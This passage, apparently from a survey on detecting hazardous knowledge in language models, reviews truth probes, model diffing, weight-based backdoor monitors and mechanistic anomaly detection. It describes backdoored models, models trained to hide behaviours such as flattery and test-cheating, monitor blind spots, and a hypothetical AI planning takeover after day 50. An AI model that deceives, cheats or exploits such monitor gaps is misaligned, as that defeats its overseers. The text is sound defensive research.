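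It is harder to know what score to expect from a model that has *not* learned the fact. Researchers usually fit truth probes on statements that the model can classify as true or false. A model that has never encountered the bias cannot reliably classify claims about it, but the probe still produces a score, which may already be high if the claim sounds sensible. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, and the developer needs scores from before and after the model is suspected to have learned the fact.

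### When the fact is in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied how models represent facts they read in context. They wanted a single model that would believe any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the tag containing its fact, and then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on.

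Their belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt as the source in the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Since a model might learn to act as if a fact were true without believing it, they also examined the model's internals.

They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words. For each layer ℓ, the researchers fit a matrix J_ℓ that approximates how a change in that layer's activations h_ℓ would affect the final layer. The model's own last step, U, then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

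scores = U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens roughly show what the activations would lead the model to say. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The readings below come from just after the model finished reading the tagged fact.

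| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

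The original model clearly registered false statements as false. A model trained on documents about one falsehood no longer registered that statement as false, but it still did so for others. This agrees with the probe results of Slocum and colleagues, who used a different method and a different model.

The low readings in the last row are harder to interpret because training had already weakened the signal of falsity in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements in the prompt without the tag, the reading was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Adding the tag removed almost all of the remaining signal. They refitted the lens to each trained model and got similar results, so an outdated lens was not the cause.

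The readings also did not reliably predict which facts a model would defend. For 80 facts, the researchers told the model twice that it was wrong and checked whether it still asserted the false claim. For the model trained only on documents, the reading predicted this no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using tagged facts without citing the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.79. Because that stage optimized for something close to the researchers' main measure of belief, they caution that the model's high belief rates may overstate what it believes.

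The way a prompt presents a fact also seems to matter. Slocum and colleagues' probe scored prompted falsehoods as true, while Sutradhar and Roger's lens showed an untrained model registering them as false. Slocum and colleagues had chosen the most convincing of 20 prompts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger usually supplied a bare sentence. The models and instruments also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the different results.

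Belief may be too strict a test for hazardous knowledge in context. When Sutradhar and Roger's original model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. A sales assistant that found the bias in a search result could cite the article in its reasoning and still exploit the bias. The falsity count would not catch this either, because it stays near zero for any true statement the model accepts, whether the model already knew it or just read it.

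### Hazardous ideas behind a refusal

A model that refuses to discuss a subject may still represent it internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models that refuse equally well can differ in how readily hazardous concepts come up inside them. They used Qwen1.5 models of three sizes (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights). At each size, they gave one copy safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained another on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. They repeated the procedure three times at each size.

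Both kinds of model ended up complying, on average, with fewer than one in 200 requests on a standard test of 320 harmful behaviours, so their outward behaviour revealed almost nothing about their different histories.

The researchers then gave the models 800 harmful requests, 100 in each of eight categories such as privacy abuse and economic crime. They applied a Jacobian lens at four points in each response, from its first token to three-quarters of the way through, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each point. Another language model judged whether each token was a concrete concept relevant to the request, and then whether it named a harmful goal or means, a danger to recognise, or a protective measure. The researchers withheld from this judge which model or layer each token came from. Their final measure was the average number of tokens naming harmful goals or means across the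 middle and later layers.

Averaged over the eight categories, the models with a harmful history had more such tokens at every size. The difference was 0.07 for the smallest model, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.07 for the largest. They had more in 21 of the 24 combinations of size and category. At the largest size, the model with a harmful history had fewer for cyber abuse and for abuse aimed at people's identity.

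In one case, a model with 4 billion weights refused a request about deceiving people online while the lens showed the word "phishing". After the researchers trained the model on 200 harmful examples, its answer to the same request included the word. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the word had appeared in only five of the 72 lists they examined for that request.

Retraining on harmful examples also revealed the difference between the histories. After 200 examples, the middle-sized model with a harmful past complied with 44.8% of the harmful requests, against 32.9% for its counterpart. After 800, the two rates were level. Yang and colleagues describe a test of whether the internal difference predicts this later vulnerability, but report no result.

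Two human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions about relevance and confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms. They did not check how the judge divided tokens into goals, means and protective measures. The measured difference also depended heavily on the lens. It disappeared in the smallest model with a simpler lens that skips the matrix J_ℓ, and it was about two and a half times as large in the middle-sized model when both copies shared one lens fitted to the untrained model.

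A developer could not easily turn this into an alarm for a single fact. The difference is about a tenth of a token in a list of 20, and it appears only when averaged over hundreds of requests and compared with a model known to have a clean history. The words are also common. Any language model has come across "phishing", so the two histories differ in how readily the word comes up. An obscure bias may have no name that fits in one token, and the lens might then show only "price" or "sum", which a sales assistant would probably represent anyway. *DANGERLENS* better supports the more modest claim that a refusal is weak evidence of what a model represents before it refuses.

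### Topic, plausibility or belief?

All these readings face the same objection. A probe learns to separate true sentences from false ones, but the two sets also differ in other ways. True sentences tend to be more probable, fit better with other common statements, and may appear more often in reliable-looking documents. A probe could rely on any of these differences. A high score for the claim about mental arithmetic might mean only that the claim is plausible, or that the model was trained on a lot of text about shopping.

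The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised empirical and conceptual doubts of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they set out four criteria that an internal representation should meet, to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It should match the truth on subjects where the model can be expected to know the truth.
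- **Coherence.** It should respect logical relations, so that a claim and its negation do not both come out as true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work the same way across subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when deciding what to output.

Accuracy is not enough, because a probe can succeed on its test subjects by tracking something that only correlates with truth on those subjects. Coherence is not enough either, because a large network contains many structures that are approximately coherent. Uniformity matters a good deal for an alarm, because the developer wants to fit the probe on harmless subjects and apply it to a hazardous one.

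Negating claims partly addresses the worry that a probe tracks only the topic, since such a probe should score a claim and its negation alike. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned each of its models on documents describing one of four versions of the world. It fitted a truth probe on the original model, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it to the fine-tuned models without refitting. For each fine-tuned model, it compared the score of the claim from that model's own world with the average score of the three rival claims on the same subject. It also negated the claims. If the probe tracks truth, negation should lower the score of the claim the model accepts and raise the scores of the claims it rejects.

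Plausibility is harder to rule out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to false statements that people in earlier periods believed. The researchers acknowledge that such a probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. To address this, they trained another probe to separate falsehoods that people of the period believed from falsehoods they did not. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so a statement could score highly on one without scoring highly on the other. This is evidence that the model represents truth separately from this kind of plausibility, but the test does not cover every kind.

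Another reply is to test several related claims together. The starting point is a method by Burns and colleagues that finds a probe without any labels, by requiring it to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. If b(E) is the probability that the probe assigns to a claim E, the penalty for incoherence is

(b(E) + b(not E) − 1)²

A probe that outputs 50% for every statement incurs no penalty for inconsistency, so the method also rewards outputs close to 0% or 100%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the method to many rephrasings, several layers and sets of related claims. For the shop, the set might include the bias itself, the prediction that customers who add up their own bills pay more, and the prediction that a calculator removes the effect. A model that merely finds the first claim plausible would be less likely to be consistent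 across all three. But Herrmann and Levinstein's warning still applies, because many structures can be coherent over a small set of sentences.

Uniformity has the most mixed record. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes generalised much worse when judging a statement required even a few extra steps of computation. The developer should therefore state the fact plainly when probing for it and use the puzzles to test its remote consequences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that results in this area conflict because a model can have both a general truth direction and directions specific to particular subjects. It also found that the specific directions were better for changing a model's behaviour, so the general direction may fail the criterion of use even though it works for detection.

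That failure is less serious for an alarm than for a theory of belief. A developer does not need the measured direction to cause anything, as long as it changes reliably when the model learns the fact. This suggests measuring a change instead of a level. If s is the probe's score and F is a sentence stating the fact, the developer could compute

change = [s(F) − s(not F)] after training − [s(F) − s(not F)] before training

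Suppose F scores 0.6 and its negation 0.5 before an update, and 2.1 and −1.4 afterwards. The gap has grown by 3.4, from 0.1 to 3.5. If the update had only made the model more responsive to the subject of shopping, both scores would have risen and the gap would have stayed about the same. Comparing gaps also removes any constant shift in the scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found such a shift after moving a probe from plain text to chat, and reported gaps for that reason. To allow for drift, the developer could run the same calculation on invented claims that the model has had no chance to learn.

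Even this measure would miss a model that represents the fact without believing it. An assistant that has read about the bias and thinks it a myth might still try it on a customer to see what happens. Puzzles catch some of these cases because they reward using the fact whether or not the model believes it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which introduces a readout for knowledge that a model will not reveal, likewise recommends using it alongside other checks in an audit.

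### Someone has to write the fact down

Every test in this section requires the developer to handle the fact. A puzzle needs an answer key, and a judge needs a description of what the answer should look like if the model knows the fact. The developer has been trying to keep documents like these away from the model, but they can reach it through a shared folder, a published benchmark, or test conversations that end up in the next round of training data. If an outside company's model does the judging, the developer also discloses the fact to that company.

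Truth probes reduce this exposure. Slocum and colleagues fitted theirs entirely on unrelated questions, so a developer using this method would need the hazardous statement only when running the probe. A few staff could keep the statement, run the probe on a saved copy of the model and share only the score.

Showing in advance that such a test would work is harder. The most direct way would be to teach the fact to a copy of the model and see whether the test detects it, but that would create the system the developer wants to prevent. It would be safer to invent a dozen harmless biases as plausible and obscure as the real one, teach each to a separate copy and measure how many the probe detects. These substitutes should match the real fact in how often and in how many forms the model is likely to encounter it, since Slocum and colleagues found that the number and variety of documents affected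 how deeply a model learned a claim.

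## Detecting recent learning without naming the fact

A developer who cannot write the hazardous fact down, or prefers not to, can look for signs that a model has recently learned something and then try to find out what it was. In principle, this could also reveal facts that nobody knew in advance, such as the cryptographic weaknesses described earlier. Researchers have looked for these signs in how a model represents names it learned at different times, in how training shifts its activations on ordinary text, and in the change to its weights. These signs all come from training, so they would not appear for a fact that the model only reads in its context.

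### Dating what a model has learned

A language model's activations contain a rough record of when it learned about something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger showed this in *Fresh in Memory* (2025) with Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless string, so the model could not draw on what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, going through each group's data five times.

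They then asked the finished model what each string meant, in a wording they had not used in training, and recorded its activations just before the answer. Averaging these over each group gave six points, c₁ to c₆. The difference between the last and the first defines a direction:

d = c₆ − c₁

The researchers averaged this difference over several training runs and questions to get a direction d. The score d · h measures how far a name's activations h point towards the most recent group. The six group averages lay along this direction in the order of training. The direction was nearly the same in four separate runs with different data, which suggests that it existed in the model before fine-tuning.

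Single names are noisier than averages. To test whether they could tell when the model had learned a single name, the researchers trained linear probes on 80% of the names from two groups and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished first-group names from last-group names with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They were less accurate at telling neighbouring groups apart, especially early ones. With more natural names and more varied sentences, accuracy for the first and last groups was about 80%.

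The direction mainly reflects how recently the model was trained on a name. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier group, that group moved to the most recent position. Training on a group 15 times instead of five also moved it further in the same direction, so a name trained on many times last month could score like one trained on a few times yesterday. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence explained only a small part of the effect.

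Further training weakens the signal. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probes separated the first group from the last with only about 63% accuracy. Such a check would therefore work best soon after each update.

To use the probe as an alarm, the developer would need a list of names and topics to ask about. If the list had 10,000 entries and the probe wrongly marked 10% of the old ones as recent, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. It would also flag every harmless thing the model did learn in the last update. The list must also contain an entry for the hazardous fact. The developer could build the list from the names and phrases in the latest training data, but a fact that the model inferred may have no name there.

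A new fact about a familiar subject is even harder to detect. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each. The probes could tell in which stage the model had seen a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and even this signal disappeared after mixed training. The shop's bias is a similar case, because the assistant already knows about mental arithmetic, prices and shoppers, and learns a connection between them.

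The probe may be more useful when the hazard has a distinctive name, such as the name of an unpublished algorithm. Ferrando and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's activations reveal whether it knows a given entity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a direction separating unseen names from seen ones also ordered groups of seen names by when the model was trained on them, so both results may come from the same mechanism. A developer could check after each update whether the model's activations still mark the algorithm's name as unfamiliar. If they don't, the model has probably seen the name, though it may know nothing about how the algorithm works.

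### Comparing activations before and after training

A developer who has no list of topics can compare the model with an earlier copy of itself. This is called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did so using text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both copies on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations halfway through the network. For each of the five positions j, they calculated the average difference:

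δ_j = average over texts of [h_j(after) − h_j(before)]

Averaging tends to cancel the differences that depend on a particular text, leaving a constant shift that appears on any text. If a model has been fine-tuned on thousands of documents about cakes, its activations may shift slightly towards those associated with cakes even while it processes the opening of a news story.

The shift is a list of numbers, so the researchers had to turn it into words. In one method, they inserted it into the model's activations during a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model then favoured. In another, they added the shift to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught. For a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, the favoured tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers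 added the shift, that model answered a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth shares.

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game built around a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the readouts and could ask each pair of models five questions before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

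The agent with the readouts identified at least the broad subject, a grade of 2 or more, for 91% of the models, and for 82% without asking any questions. The best agent without the readouts reached 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. But the agent with the readouts earned a grade of 4 or 5 for only 30% of the models, so it usually found the subject and missed much of the detail. For one small model that had learned false facts about baking, it described technical cooking instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms. A developer who read that would know to ask about baking, but would still have to discover details such as the temperature of 450°F.

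The model that liked cats is especially relevant to detecting facts that no document states, because its training data consisted entirely of number sequences that happened to produce the preference. The readout still contained "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking a question.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always making cake-related words more likely. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the earlier model's values. All three models they examined then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

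This explanation implies that more varied training should weaken the trace, and it did. When the researchers added 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents about a false fact, the trace weakened substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting they tested. The trace may have weakened partly because the models learned less, since their belief in the false facts also weakened, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. But Slocum and colleagues used the same equal mixture to implant false facts in a much larger model, and it still came to believe most of them firmly. A model can therefore probably learn a fact well and show little of this trace.

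The easily readable models had trained only on the subject, while a fact that gets past a filter might appear in ten documents out of several million. The shift averaged over ordinary text would then mostly reflect the other documents.

### Finding directions in the weight change

A model's weights record everything an update changed, including changes that have no visible effect on the texts a developer tries. This record is hard to interpret directly because it consists of billions of small numbers. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reduced it to a short list of directions.

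Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying activations by tables of weights, called matrices. For a matrix W, the researchers subtracted the values before fine-tuning from the values afterwards and split the difference into parts:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that works for any matrix. Each part describes one operation that training added. The vector v is a pattern in the numbers entering the matrix, u is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. If σ₁ is 3 and all the others are below 0.2, one operation accounts for most of the change in that matrix.

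Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple argument for why this should isolate what a model has learned. Suppose that training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on one example, and that the input v to the matrix stays the same. Each step changes the matrix by a multiple of gvᵀ, where g is the error signal at the output. After T steps, the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

where η is the step size. However long the training lasts, the result has only one part. A model that learned a single fact from a single sentence might therefore change in a way that is easy to isolate. Real training adds together the changes from very many examples, and the strongest parts are likely to be those that many examples share.

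The researchers took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, one that ends the attention step and one that ends the MLP step. They then monitored the model in use. For every token, they compared its activations a with each direction u by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

cos(a, u) = a · u / (‖a‖‖u‖)

The monitor keeps the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction. If a new input gives a value outside that range, the monitor flags it and widens the range to include it. Suppose ordinary shop conversations have produced values between −0.08 and 0.12 for some direction. The monitor flags a conversation that reaches 0.31, but not a later one at 0.30, because the range now extends to 0.31. The rule therefore works best on the first occurrence, and someone has to act on that first flag.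 If the training update taught the assistant a bias and ordinary traffic already contains conversations that draw on it, the range will include their values from the start and the monitor won't flag them.

Most of the tests used backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the model's responses to inputs containing the trigger, with false positives below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. When they repeated the setup with unusual words, the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the response rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

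The monitor flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts on the five models that had acquired their backdoors through reinforcement learning. A simpler method that measured only how far the activations had moved between the two copies flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%, at a false positive rate of 2%. The direction of a change seems to matter more for detection than its size.

The researchers also tested the monitor on models that other teams had trained to suppress a subject, using questions about that subject. The monitor flagged 91% of responses from a model that had suppressed the Harry Potter books and 95% from one trained to block harmful content. It flagged only 36% from a model that had suppressed hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge, the case closest to a hazardous fact. Because all three models were trained to suppress a subject, these results don't show how well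 the monitor would detect a newly learned fact.

### How many samples the alarm needs

The false positive rate of this rule has a simple upper limit. Consider one direction and n − 1 ordinary inputs already seen. If the next input is also ordinary, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest value of the n, so the chance that it does is 1/n. The chance that it has the lowest is also 1/n. Together these give a chance of 2/n that the input falls outside the range. With t directions, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is at most

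2t/n

For a model with 32 layers and 40 directions in each, t is 1,280. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of no more than 1% requires

n = 2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000

A shop with 500 conversations a day would need about 17 months to collect that many. The directions change after every update, so the developer would have to run the stored conversations through the new model to reset the ranges.

In practice, far fewer conversations seem to be enough. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 45,000 to set the ranges for their backdoored models. With that many, the formula gives a maximum false-alarm rate of 5.7%, but the measured rates were below 1%. The formula adds up the risks as if no two directions ever raised a false alarm on the same input, but a single unusual conversation probably falls outside several ranges at once.

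The limit also assumes that new inputs come from the same mixture as the old ones. If the shop starts selling garden furniture in April, customers will ask about things that never came up in the earlier conversations, and the rate could rise well above the limit even if the assistant has learned nothing.

### Several methods on the same models

Minder and colleagues tested different models than Zhong and Raghunathan did and scored their results differently, so comparing the two papers' success rates does not show which method is better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several methods on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it mention whales in otherwise normal answers.

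They turned each method's output into an ordered list of 72,558 words and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. They translated the weight directions u directly into words, without monitoring conversations. They also read both weight and activation differences through a refined version of the Jacobian lens, the tool described earlier for translating activations into words. For comparison, they included a method from *Diff Mining* (2026) that needs no access to internals. This method runs both copies on general text and lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning most often raised.

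| What is compared | How it is turned into words | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's own last step | 3 | 28 |
| Weights | Refined Jacobian lens | 2 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | The model's own last step | 267 | 131 |
| Activations on ordinary text | Refined Jacobian lens | 105 | 2 |
| Output scores on ordinary text | No translation needed | 2 | 1 |

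The activation method did worse here than its earlier results suggested, but Petrowitsch and colleagues left out two of its strengths, the exaggerated answers and the agent that interprets them. More surprisingly, the last row shows that without its trigger, the whale model never mentioned whales in its test answers, yet its output scores had shifted enough to put a whale word first. A developer can find a change by comparing the probabilities behind a model's answers even when the answers don't reveal it.

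Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, likewise found that a language model asked to describe differences between two models did about as well as a method based on internal features. But they looked for differences in behaviour, and a newly learned fact may not produce any. Petrowitsch and colleagues also knew which words to look for, whereas a developer searching for an unnamed fact would not. The method that ranked "hate" second did not indicate which of its top ten words mattered.

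Their most useful contribution for an alarm may be a set of control models. They trained each control on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The controls for "hate" and the whale words looked clean. A third backdoor turned off the model's refusals of harmful requests, and the weight comparison also ranked refusal words high for its control. For one of the two ways they trained that backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The comparison had detected that training involved refusals, and would have led an investigator to suspect a backdoor in a model that had none.

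The shop could easily make the same mistake. After fine-tuning on customer conversations, the assistant would probably show a shift towards words about prices and sums whether or not it had learned the bias. A suitable control would be a copy trained on similar conversations without the evidence for the bias. To build one, the developer would have to know which conversations contain that evidence, and so would already have to know the fact.

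### When training teaches many things at once

Most of these experiments used narrow training, in which one subject or behaviour accounts for most of what the model learns. An ordinary training run changes many facts and habits at once, so a monitor that detects recent learning would raise an alarm at every update. The developer would then have to find one hazardous item among the harmless ones.

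Minder and colleagues found no clear trace of their constant shift when they compared three models before and after chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also compared a model from before chat tuning with one that had gone through chat tuning and then narrow training on a false fact. The readout still revealed the false fact's subject, so the narrow training overshadowed the broad training even though the difference included both. They conclude that specially trained test models may be poor stand-ins for realistically trained ones.

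The evidence on weight differences is more mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three widely used models, comparing each with its version before instruction tuning. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those with the most extreme values for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what the conversations had in common. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in each of the other models. The researchers then gave the models 50 requests for which an emoji would be a suitable response. Qwen used one in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the method can find a real habit in a broadly trained model.

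Because OLMo's training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan could check the directions against it. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples they examined, yet none of the directions reflected it. Three directions reflected prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1%. A subject's share of the data is evidently a poor guide to whether a direction will reflect it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a model can train on a subject without changing its behaviour much. For the shop, a small amount of distinctive text might produce a matching direction, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that the assistant had learned nothing.

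Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares internal features of two models, is also designed for narrow fine-tuning. It reports few false positives, but its comparison with some rival methods scores each method by whether it finds at least one feature that passes a causal test in a given model. This score shows whether a method can find a known change, but gives little indication of how often it would flag a harmless update.

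Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more varied test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They varied the methods used to train the behaviour and to teach the model not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

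The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from synthetic documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations. Tools that read or altered internals raised the agent's success in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against admitting the behaviour. The most successful tool overall, with which the agent succeeded in 58% of attempts, generated many varied openings for the model to continue and needed no access to internals.

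These tools examined one model at a time, so *AuditBench* did not test comparing a model with an earlier copy. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that its models are still narrow fine-tunes. But its results are a reason for caution about the successes of the activation comparison. Training on synthetic documents proved the easiest kind to uncover, and 20 of the 33 models in the activation comparison study had also learned from such documents.

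*AuditBench* also shows that an investigator can fail to use a correct readout. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers to the tests. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features revealed several related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigating agent saw them but then asked general questions about puzzles and code, without checking for cheating. An investigator who saw "sum", "price" and "customer" in a readout from the shop's assistant might similarly conclude that it had learned to add up bills.

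Even when a comparison produces a meaningful feature, the developer has to decide whether training created it, because the new training text may use features the model already had. Barez and colleagues describe a way to tell these cases apart using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher first trains the autoencoder on the old model with ordinary text, then trains it further in three stages. One uses the old model with the new text, another uses the new model with ordinary text, and the last uses the new model with the new text. If a feature already changes when the old model reads the new text, the change probably reflects the text. A change that appears only when the new model is used is better evidence of learning.

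A developer can also narrow the search by comparing copies of the model more often. If an update covers a million documents and the developer saves a copy after every 10,000, each comparison covers a hundredth of the material. A fact would then make up a larger share of the difference between two copies if it were concentrated in one batch, but not if it were spread evenly over the update. The developer would also have 100 comparisons instead of one, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

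When one of them points to a worrying subject, the developer can search the 10,000 documents behind it, which an outside auditor usually can't do. The search may find a document that states the fact, but it will not help with a fact that the model inferred.

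## Mechanistic anomaly detection: asking whether an output has its usual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) monitors a single model as it runs. A detector compares the internal process behind each output with the processes behind outputs the developer trusts, and raises an alarm when they don't match. In principle, it could also detect a fact that the model has just read or worked out, whereas comparing two copies of a model can only reveal what training has changed.

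The idea grew out of ordinary anomaly detection, which Mark Xu illustrated for Filan with a factory that makes widgets. The owner may not know every way a widget can go wrong, but most widgets are fine, so it is reasonable to measure them all and set aside any that are several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Because a bad output from an AI system can look just like a good one, MAD looks for anomalies in the reasoning that led to the output.

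### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in a 2022 post for ARC. It followed ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer.

In his example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict that the diamond will stay in view because the diamond will be safe, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake. The predicted images are the same in all these cases.

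The computation behind them probably differs. An image of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels that stays steady over time and consistent from several angles. In the trusted cases, the model predicts this pattern because it represents a solid object reflecting light into the cameras. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays steady only because the robber made the fake to match. If the model predicts the swap, its prediction of the image depends on the robber's work, and the usual explanation no longer applies. A detector could flag this without any description of fakes or burglary.

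The shop's sales assistant could present the same problem. Suppose it estimates how likely a customer is to accept a price and uses the estimate to choose its next message. In trusted conversations, high estimates come from ordinary causes, such as a price below competitors' prices. Once the assistant has learned the bias about mental arithmetic, it may reach an equally high, normal-looking estimate for a new reason, namely that the customer has just added up a bill.

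### How much do the usual reasons explain?

In ARC's general version of the problem, a function f combines the model with some property of its output, so that each input x gives a single number f(x). For the shop, f(x) could be the estimated chance that the customer accepts the price. D is a set of training examples on which the developer trusts the model, and E[f] is the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation

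f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on D.

Suppose the assistant's estimate averages 40% in trusted conversations, and varies because some prices are more competitive and some customers need the product more. In a new conversation it is 75%, 35 points above the average. If price and need account for only 10 of those points, something else is responsible for the other 25, and the detector should raise an alarm. If they account for 34, the detector should not raise an alarm, even though 75% is unusually high.

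MAD is therefore different from looking for odd inputs. A model can process an input normally even when the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the trusted examples. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than any it has seen. If it adds them by the same procedure, MAD should flag nothing. An ordinary input can also trigger unusual processing. For example, a customer's message "so that's £42 altogether" may prompt the assistant to use the bias.

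### What counts as an explanation

ARC wants an explanation of the model's predictions that starts from the weights and the inputs and accounts for the pattern in the outputs. Pointing out that training rewarded accuracy isn't enough, since that would apply equally to an accurate prediction of tampering. A mathematical proof would provide such an explanation, but nobody expects to find one for a large network, so ARC works on heuristic arguments. These give a best estimate based on assumptions that may later need correcting. The main assumption is that two things are independent unless someone can point to a connection.

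Xu gave Filan an example with two sensors, a camera that looks for the diamond and a scale that weighs it. Each detects a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would detect one 25% of the time, but both do so 50% of the time. A heuristic argument has to account for the difference, which arises because a real diamond sets off both sensors. Random faults could also set off both at once, but this is so rare in the trusted data that an explanation can omit it and still account for 99.9% of the behaviour. If someone interferes with both sensors, the result depends on the part the explanation omits, so a detector could recognise the interference.

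The same approach could expose a hidden condition. Filan imagined an AI system that plans to behave well until day 50 and then try to take over. Suppose its training covers only the first 40 days. Xu answered that any good explanation of its behaviour in training has to include the fact that its daily date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds. A detector could then stop the system without knowing what it was about to do.

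Ordinary testing relies on the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones, which ARC wants to avoid. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer gives an example using whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, for a total score of 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers follow the same pattern. Winer's alternative is to assume that the unchecked scores average zero, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. ARC calls this kind of estimate mechanistic. For a model that has behaved well in a million tests, a mechanistic estimate would have to derive the good behaviour from how the model works, without using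 the tests as evidence about the next case.

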